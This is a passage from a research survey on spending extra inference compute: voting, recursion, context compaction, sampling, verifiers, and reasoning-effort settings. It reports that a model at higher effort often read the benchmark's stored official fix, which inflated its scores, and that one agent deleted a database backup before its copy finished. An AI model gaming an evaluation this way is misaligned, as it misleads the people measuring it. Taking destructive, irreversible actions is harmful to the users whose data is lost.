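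When Pushkin and Abbé left out the votes from the earlier position, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero. Without the look-ahead, it was 28%. They suggest that numbering the checkers could reduce the copying errors, but they didn't test this. If it works, some of LEAD's extra computation only makes up for an awkward way of writing down the board.

### When the model carries the state itself

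MAKER's program stores the position and passes it to each call. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model can keep track of the state itself. The model had to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them over 64 rounds. Each round takes three tool calls, and setting up and finishing take four more, for a total of 196. A model can't guess the digest, and a single wrong bit at any step makes it wrong.

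The driver, the model that made the calls, was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. It had to make the calls in the right order and copy the four numbers from one call to the next. Ordinary code did the arithmetic in the simpler version, while in the harder one a second copy of gpt-oss-120b, the worker, computed each result three times and returned the majority answer.

On Fireworks, one of the companies that hosted the model, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped, so the real success rate is between 20% and 62%. If errors were independent, the driver would have handled between 99.2% and 99.8% of the calls correctly. On a second host, Groq, only two runs produced a digest, and both were wrong.

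The driver caused most of the failures. Its most common mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did. The worker's arithmetic was usually right after the vote, and correcting all of it didn't fix a run in which the driver had made a mistake. Voting protected only the arithmetic, so a single driver error could still spoil everything after it.

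The largest effect came from keeping the driver's earlier reasoning in its context. When the software removed this text after each turn, runs usually collapsed within 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same words into the visible part of the reply didn't help. But in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning models did well even though the software removed their old reasoning. Perhaps gpt-oss-120b needs its earlier reasoning to appear where it did during training. The right amount of context depends on the model as well as the task, and a hosting company's software can change a result even when the weights stay the same.

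### Letting the model divide the work

In all these experiments, people listed the steps in advance, but real tasks seldom come with such a list. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They gradually lengthened the tasks and had a model classify the failures, after checking its labels against human ones on 40 runs. As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate. One agent deleted a database backup before it had finished copying the data. If most samples share a bad plan like that, voting on the individual steps won't correct it.

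Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at letting the model plan. In a preliminary version of MAKER, GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals and repeated the process on each part. It correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This was an easy test of planning, though, because multiplication has a well-known method.

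*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gave the model much more freedom. The software stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to search the input, split it up and call a language model on the pieces, if necessary thousands of times in a loop. The results stay in variables, and the model receives only short extracts from them. A recursive language model can therefore process inputs and produce answers far longer than its context window.

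They tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls that handled individual pieces. At recursion depth 0, the model could only run code. At depth 1, its code could also call an ordinary language model, and at greater depths it could call other recursive models. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Method | Questions about program code, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | Research questions over 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens | Counting labelled entries (OOLONG), 131,000 tokens | Comparing pairs of entries, 32,000 tokens |
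|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 ($0.13) | 0 (input too long) | 44 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5 with repeated summaries | 58 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58 ($0.18) | 88 ($0.44) | 36 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56 ($0.43) | 58 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58 ($0.15) | 92 ($0.51) | 58 ($0.51) | 76 ($0.39) |

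In the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the input out of the context window. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, scored 64 and 94 on them when it could read the input from a file, slightly more than the recursive model at depth 1. Calling the model on pieces of the input mattered in the last two tasks, where nearly every line affects the answer. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on the pairs task, but that task had just 20 questions, and costs varied widely between them.

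Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems built from subproblems that depend on each other. The recursive version scored 50.6% overall, compared with 38.7% for the plain model, but results varied by subject. Scores rose from 37% to 93% in chess and from 54% to 87% in logic, and fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. So in two of the five subjects, the model's own way of dividing the work was worse than not dividing it. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, mathematics rose to 32% and computer science to 46%. It is hard to tell how much of the gains came from recursion, because the recursive version could run code and the plain model apparently could not.

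*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), an independent test of the method on the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, found mixed results. On OOLONG, recursion raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi's from 86.6% to 60%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because the model had found answers but written them in the wrong format. A second level of recursion made both models worse. On a simple search task that DeepSeek had solved perfectly in 3.6 seconds, two levels took 344.5 seconds and cut its accuracy to 70%. It once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics when asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text. Each condition was run only once on 20 questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a roughly hundredfold slowdown.

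The poor results at greater depth may partly reflect the models' weak coding. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder, which made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, also fell from 48 to 26 on OOLONG when a second level of recursion was added. Training helps with this. After training on 1,000 examples of recursive runs on unrelated tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28% and ran more than three times faster.

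### Isolated subtasks and longer problems

Splitting a task can also change what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that uses an ordinary chain of thought with one that solves each subproblem in a fresh context. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, the recursive model opens one context for the square and, inside that, another for the doubling. The doubling returns 4, and the square returns 6, the last digit of 16. The outer context receives only the 6, adds 1 and gives 7.

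Both models trained on the same computations. On new problems of the same kind, the recursive model needed fewer training examples, but the ordinary model caught up when given enough data. The ordinary model's accuracy collapsed on problems whose written-out solutions were only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on problems with much longer solutions.

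An ordinary chain leaves every earlier result in view. If an inner result always equals the final answer in the training data, the model can learn to copy it, because copying fits that data as well as the correct rule does. A fresh context doesn't contain the earlier result, so the model can't copy it. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a model can be perfect on complete chains and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone.

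This result is promising for compute extrapolation because it suggests that a model can handle longer tasks if each call resembles those it was trained on. The approach requires each subproblem's description to contain everything needed to solve it. That is true of nested arithmetic, but a clause in a contract may depend on a definition forty pages earlier, in which case a person or the model has to notice the dependency and include the definition.

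### Summaries in working agents

Most deployed agents use the simpler method of compaction, replacing earlier text with a summary. In the version *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the agent also keeps the most recent steps word for word. Agents often compact their text long before the context window is full, because models get less accurate as the text grows, even when all the relevant facts are still in it. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured losses of 13.9% to 85%.

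Summarising an agent's record usually removes 90% to 99% of its tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Agents then spend time and tokens rediscovering what they had just learned. The quality of the summary also affects how well an agent performs. *CompactionRL* tested the same agent with different summarising models, and the best of them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 49.0% to 55.5%.

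It also matters when an agent summarises its context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that waits until its context window is nearly full has already worked for many steps with outdated or wrong text in view. But an agent that summarises at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subtask and lose facts it still needs. The alternative is to let the model decide when to summarise based on the state of the work.

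Developers can train models to write better summaries, but the training signal is weak. Each summary includes the previous one, and the model receives a reward only at the end of the job. If the job fails, developers can't easily tell which summary left out the crucial fact. *RECAP* (2026) therefore proposes adding a reward that directly measures each summary's effect.

Training cannot make a short summary work for every task. Summaries did not help GPT-5 compare pairs of entries, because any entry might matter. It scored 0.1 with or without them. For such tasks, the agent must be able to return to the original text, as recursive language models can.

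### Teams of agents

A team of agents that divides a job uses more tokens than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give the single agent similar resources. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 such comparisons from eight studies, in which the single model could either draw several samples or use the same budget as the team. Teams were more accurate in only 26% of the comparisons, and their accuracy was about four percentage points lower on average. Excluding one study that pulls the average down, teams are still about three points behind. A review of agent research, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), describes similar findings for questions that require combining several facts, where single agents matched or beat several team designs when both used the same number of reasoning tokens.

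In the experiments of *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups that organised themselves used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination and had no confirmed advantage over the coverage of independent attempts. The theory in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) includes a further limit for larger teams. The agent that combines the results can read only as many messages as fit in its context window, so if all members report to it directly, extra members beyond some point can't contribute.

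Teams can still save time when the parts of a job are short and separate. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a team built from an 8-billion-parameter model took an average of 7.9 seconds to answer, compared with 21.8 seconds for the same model working alone and 32.9 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model. The team made more calls, but each was short, while the single agent had to reprocess its whole history at every turn.

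## Experiments: what extra samples, revision and longer thinking buy at a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed sum to spend on a question can buy several complete answers, one answer with a critique and a rewrite, or one longer chain of thought. Several answers help only if at least one of them is right and the system then submits a right one. Therefore

final accuracy = coverage × conversion,

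where conversion is the share of covered problems, those with at least one correct sample, on which the system submits a correct answer. If ten samples cover 90% of the problems but the system picks a right answer on only two thirds of these, its accuracy is 60%. A model that is right 65% of the time at the first attempt does better at a tenth of the price.

### How coverage grows

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on sets of mathematics and programming tasks. For nearly every model, coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one sample) rose steadily with the number of samples. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one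 attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time with one attempt.

Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in samples added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each gain cost ten times as much as the one before. A few samples from a cheap model could still be good value. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

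In programming, unit tests identify working solutions. For mathematics problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and learned scoring models. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The best selection method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so conversion, which is accuracy divided by coverage, fell from 49% to 42%.

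Average accuracy is a poor guide to how fast coverage will grow. The same Llama model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates from the recorded answers that ten samples cover only 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96%. A second model, Gemma-7B, also struggled with most of those 44 problems, so mixing the two models helps less than one might expect.

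### Small models against larger ones

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested on the MATH benchmark whether extra samples could replace a larger network. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that they had trained further to revise its answers and to score individual steps of a solution. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 samples.

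On easier questions, revising the answer repeatedly worked well because the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder questions needed separate attempts or a search that could try different approaches. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the method according to difficulty matched its accuracy with about a quarter of the compute.

A further experiment compared the small model with one about 14 times larger at equal total compute, including training. A larger model takes more compute to train and to generate each token. If it will answer few questions, training accounts for most of the total, and the small model can use the compute saved on training for its answers. In that case, the small model did better on the easy and intermediate questions and on some hard ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and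 training the larger model was the better use of compute.

The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because Snell and colleagues did not count the 2,048 samples used to estimate difficulty as part of its compute. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported that a model with one billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. It also found that the best method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

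### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, objected that these gains depend on the verifier. They sampled at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and kept the ones that passed its unit tests. Some of these programs failed a much larger set of hidden tests, and such false positives were more common among the passing programs of weaker models.

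Sampling until a program passes the tests doesn't reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 85% of a weak model's passing programs are right, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves, and for some weak models it was zero. A proof checker accepts no false proofs, so this limit doesn't apply to formal mathematics.

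Iyengar derives a formula for the simplest case. Each sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being correct after N samples is

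(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches one as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. For a fairly good verifier with τ = 90% and f = 5%, the formula gives:

| Samples | Coverage, p = 10% | Correct submission, p = 10% | Coverage, p = 1% | Correct submission, p = 1% |
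|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 63% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% | 100% | 15% |

On the harder problem, right answers are so rare that most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Extra samples therefore help least on hard problems, where a developer would most want them, unless the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer.

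Adding judges doesn't always solve this, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to 500 MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Adding judges can even make the results worse. Suppose half of all answers are right and each judge accepts a right answer with probability 90%. Of the wrong answers, 40% look plausible, and each judge accepts these with probability 75%. No judge accepts the other wrong answers. With one judge, 75% of the accepted answers are right. A majority vote among very many judges accepts all the right answers but also all the plausible wrong ones, so only 71% of the accepted answers are right. Real judges met the condition for such a drop on the MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

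### SELF-POT: five cheap models with every call charged

Most of these studies covered one or two subjects, and few counted the cost of choosing an answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SELF-POT, a benchmark that covers four subjects and counts the dollar cost of every model call. Its 350 tasks comprise 60 mathematics problems, 100 competitive programming problems, 160 agent tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and 30 command-line tasks. The researchers fixed the tasks before running any model on them.

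Five low-priced reasoning models took part: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. Each answered once, with up to 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming, and then again under methods with two or four times that allowance:

- The first method drew two answers. In programming it kept the program that passed more of the example tests printed with the problem.
- The second drew three answers and had the same model judge which was best.
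- The third had the model criticise its answer and then revise it. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next could do this, because the others' context windows were too small.

An agent's actions can't be undone, so in the two agent domains the first two methods compared two or four written plans and carried out only one. The third paused for a review every two steps. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a single answer from the same model.

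| Domain | Two samples or plans | Three samples and a judge, or four plans | Revision or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

In programming, the second sample turned 31 failures into successes and caused no new failures. New failures were unlikely because a correct first program passes all the printed examples and the method keeps the earlier program in a tie, so the second program can't displace it.

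Three samples scored worse than one mainly because the step that chose between them failed. Together the five models solved 419 of their 500 problems with a single answer and 376 when a judge chose from three, although at least one of the three was correct for 457 problems. Yang and colleagues found that most of the losses occurred when the judge returned no usable choice and the software submitted nothing. When they replayed the same samples and submitted the first program in such cases, the total rose to 437. When they chose programs using the examples printed in the problems instead of the judge, it rose to 453, and the cost fell by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

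On the same samples, conversion was therefore 82% with the judge and 99% with the example tests. GLM-5 had a correct program for 88 problems, and submitted a correct one for 55 with the judge and 87 with the tests. The third sample added little, since two samples with the same tests had already solved 450.

On mathematics problems, which have no example tests, the judge helped four of the five models but wasn't clearly better than a majority vote. Across 292 saved sets of three answers, the judge with a fallback chose correctly 186 times and the vote 182 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting was 12% to 21% cheaper. Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer for 38 of the 60 problems, but its judge chose a correct answer for only 30.

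Whether the extra spending is worthwhile also depends on what else the money could buy. The next table compares Flash, the best of the five, with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once, and gives the cost per task.

| Domain | Flash, once | Flash, two samples or plans | Flash, three and a judge, or four plans | Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7% ($0.051) | 78.3% ($0.098) | 86.7% ($0.176) | 95.0% ($0.103) |
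| Programming | 99% ($0.013) | 99% ($0.027) | 96% ($0.077) | 93% ($0.028) |
| App workflows | 48.7% ($0.020) | 51.2% ($0.020) | 50.6% ($0.026) | 92.5% ($0.097) |
| Command line | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.363) | 10.0% ($0.438) | 43.3% ($1.930) |

In mathematics, Flash solved 46 of the 60 problems for about $3, and the judge method solved six more for an additional $7.50. That is $1.25 for each extra solution, compared with about seven cents for each of the first 46. Opus solved 57 for just over $6. DeepSeek charges half as much at off-peak times, which would bring Flash's cost with the judge down to $0.088 per problem, slightly below that of Opus, though Opus would still be more accurate. In programming, Flash had almost nothing left to gain. (Opus would also have scored 99% if the test environment had included a common software library, numpy.)

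The agent results are harder to interpret. 117 of the 160 workflow runs with GPT-OSS broke down at some stage of the method, as did 159 with MiniMax, often before the model took any action. These runs mainly measured whether the models could follow the required format, so we can't tell from them whether comparing plans is useful.

SELF-POT ran each combination of model, method and task only once, and no method used more than four times the allowance of a single answer. Flash's six-problem gain in mathematics is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The programming replays are the most reliable result because they apply different rules to the same answers.

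### When revision makes answers worse

Revision has a similar accounting rule. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. After revision, p(1 − d) of the answers are still right and (1 − p)r have become right. Subtracting the original p gives the change in accuracy:

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd.

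Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. The model gains 0.2 × 20% = 4 points and loses 0.8 × 10% = 8 points, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, and the developer still pays for the extra calls. At the same rates, a model that starts at 40% gains 12 points and loses 4, so its accuracy rises to 48%.

Revision helps only while p is below r/(r + d), which is two thirds in this example. As a model's first answers improve, it must therefore also get better at recognising which are correct, or revision will start to lower its accuracy. Outside feedback can help keep d low. For example, the software can skip revision when a program already passes every available test.

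In SELF-POT's static tasks, revision changed very little. Flash recovered two mathematics answers, one of which had been blank, and lost one program because a critique hit its token limit and the software submitted nothing. In the workflows, Flash completed 55 of the 160 jobs with a review every two steps, down from 78 without them. It completed 11 jobs that it had failed without reviews, but failed 34 that it had completed without them. These were separate runs, so some of the changes are due to chance, but the overall drop is statistically significant after correction. The agent couldn't go back to an earlier draft, since its actions had already changed the apps.

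### Longer thinking and effort settings

Lengthening the chain of thought avoids having to choose between samples, but the chain can become too long, a problem researchers call overthinking. Marjanović and colleagues found this in DeepSeek's R1.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested the effort settings of eight recent models. They used the 2026 AIME exam, GPQA and two sets of agent tasks, 89 from Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software). Some of the accuracy figures are:

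| Model and test | None | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 82.4% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | Not available | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 65.9% | 61.4% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
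| DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro corrected | 56.8% | 54.5% | 61.4% | 72.7% |

On the exam questions, most of the gain came from going from no reasoning to a little. On the agent tasks, models usually solved more at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks when it went from "high" to "xhigh", but lost eight it had solved before. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest settings.

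These losses may be due to chance rather than the extra thinking, because each agent task ran only once per setting. If a task has a 70% chance of success at both settings, the low-effort run will succeed and the high-effort run will fail 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this on 113 other software tasks with four runs at each setting. Four of five models still lost between 2 and 11 tasks from the lowest to the highest setting, but at rates comparable to chance. The study is good evidence that high effort doesn't guarantee success on a particular task, but weak evidence that it makes particular tasks harder.

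The extra cost is much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at "low" to $1.24 at "xhigh", partly because the agent made 28 calls instead of 15 and each call added a charge for rereading its growing history. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

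Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to read the official fix, which the original SWE-Bench Pro left in the project's stored history. The model read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at "xhigh". When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings, so its gain from higher effort disappeared. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 still improved by 16 to 18 points between the low and high ends of their effort ranges. With only 44 tasks, all of these percentages are uncertain by more than ten points either way.

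A cheaper policy is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only after a failed check. On the 113 software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% with two low-effort attempts at an average cost of $1.69, 76.8% with a low attempt followed by an "xhigh" one at $3.80, and 79.9% with two "xhigh" attempts at $6.04. Higher effort therefore adds capability here that repeating a low-effort attempt does not. But the policy requires a reliable check, such as a test suite. Asking the models to choose their own effort level from the task description did not consistently improve on choosing at random.

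In other experiments from late 2026, the effect of effort varied with the model and the task. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that required initiative, Kimi wrote more text at high effort but used its tools much less, and its success rate fell from 52% to 27%. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8%, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture only builds more reasoning on the mistake.

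Thinking also takes time, which matters in real-time tasks. In *LOLPlay* (2026), models played League of Legends in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while its response time more than doubled from low to high. The three-task drop could be due to chance, but neither of the other two models benefited from high effort.

Inverse scaling is a fall in accuracy as reasoning gets longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found it on tasks designed to provoke it, but models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Training can sometimes remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose accuracy collapsed or fluctuated as their reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well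 as the answer, longer reasoning raised accuracy up to a peak of about 77%, and the best chains were only 35 to 40 tokens long.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Coverage offers a way to test whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to solve new problems or only makes solutions they could already produce more likely. If the training adds new ability, the trained model should solve problems that its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, can't solve even with many samples.

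*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, with 128 samples per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at least once than its trained version did.

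An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 samples, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on 25 very hard problems from one test, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples, so it had acquired something new from R1.

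Later evidence supports part of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each within 64 samples. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

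The weak point of the argument is the word "never", because the model changes during training. Once it has learned to solve easier problems, it may be able to solve ones it couldn't solve at the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training doesn't take advantage of this, since the model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. A curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, is meant to prepare the model to solve them.

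The length of training may matter too. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some tasks the base model had failed at every number of samples they tried. In the study of the 29 problems, most of the early gain came from learning the required answer format, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% with a grader that ignored formatting. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the effect of the training to "a few decisions the base model would not make".

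Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, and they leave open whether much more training would reverse their result. Their finding seems right for the moderate amounts of training they studied, but it doesn't establish what the largest current models have learned.

Even there, making existing answers more likely can matter a lot in practice. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only with a nearly perfect verifier, while a trained model that solves it half the time needs little or no selection. The difference is even larger on long tasks, where errors compound. In a task with 20 stages, raising the success rate per stage from 50% to 95% increases the chance of finishing from about one in a million to 36%. Training may achieve this without teaching the model any step that the base model could never take.

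## Experiments: extra computation where answers are hard to check

Reinforcement learning and selection among samples both rely on a verifier, and answers in programming and formal mathematics are easy to verify. A stock recommendation takes days to check, and luck can make a bad one look good. An expert has to spend time assessing an architect's drawings, and two experts may disagree about a research plan. If reasoning models improve only where answers are easy to check, inference scaling improves performance in mathematics, programming and a few similar subjects rather than general capability.

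A model doesn't need a verifier when it answers to use a longer chain of thought. If it learned to compare alternatives and look for contradictions on checkable problems, it might do the same with a contract or a business plan. Sun and colleagues found that agents at higher effort spent more of their work checking themselves, which made the runs longer but didn't necessarily change the outcome. Without an outside check, the benefit depends on whether more thinking improves the model's own judgement.

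### Choosing a direction in a long task

An agent on a long job has to decide which hypothesis to test or which design to build on, often well before it can see the result. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TASTE-Bench, a test of such decisions built from records of earlier agent runs. It has 390 questions from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. Each question gives the task, the work so far and two possible directions, and the model must choose one without seeing what happened next.

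The researchers took the right answers from what happened later. In some cases, two attempts at the same task went in different directions and only one succeeded. In others, a single agent tried one direction, failed, and finished the task another way. A panel of judge models then removed questions that all the judges could answer from the wording alone, and questions whose answer was not clear from the full record. Two people who could see the outcomes reviewed 100 of the remaining questions, and 170 of their 172 clear judgements agreed with the recorded answer.

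Each model answered every question twice, with the two directions in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

Pan and colleagues then ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at three effort settings each, with the same questions, prompt and token limit, and collected 6,024 responses. From the lowest setting to the highest, Sol's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points and Luna's rose by 2.2. With about 500 questions, each score is uncertain by at least four points either way, so a small benefit is possible. Neither change was nearly as large as Sol's gain from a little reasoning on the AIME exam.

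The researchers suggest that the evidence needed to choose correctly often doesn't exist yet when the model has to answer. A judge model sorted the questions by how much foresight they required. Average accuracy was 62.3% on questions where the record already contained a decisive fact, and 21.0%, about chance, on those where the answer depended on substantial later work. Both GPT-5.6 models reasoned longest on the questions that depended on later work.

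Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because higher effort didn't clearly help even when the decisive fact was visible. But some of those facts may look decisive only in hindsight, since the judge model had the right answer when it sorted the questions. The questions are also harder than typical decisions. Every question from a single run involves a wrong direction that was tempting enough for an agent to have taken it.

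Two other approaches look more promising than thinking longer. One is for a software agent to try both directions and run the tests, which is roughly how the researchers found the right answers. This also uses inference compute, but it needs a verifier at the end. The other is to train the model. Pan and colleagues had a teacher model with access to the better direction explain it, then trained a student model on the explanations. The student chose better on unseen tasks and solved more of a separate set of software tasks. This gain came from a better model, and the training signal came from outcomes that someone had already checked.

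### Picking stocks

Stock picking has an objective result, but the result arrives late and reflects both skill and luck. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) varied the effort setting of three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and kept everything else fixed. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 US stocks using price and trading data, news, or news with the company names removed. A program then bought the ten stocks with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest, held these positions for five days and deducted trading costs of 0.1% whenever it bought or sold.

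The main comparison was between low reasoning effort and no reasoning, or minimal reasoning for Gemini, whose reasoning can't be turned off completely. Across three models and three kinds of input, low effort gave a better return in six of the nine comparisons and a worse return in the other three, but none of the differences was statistically reliable.

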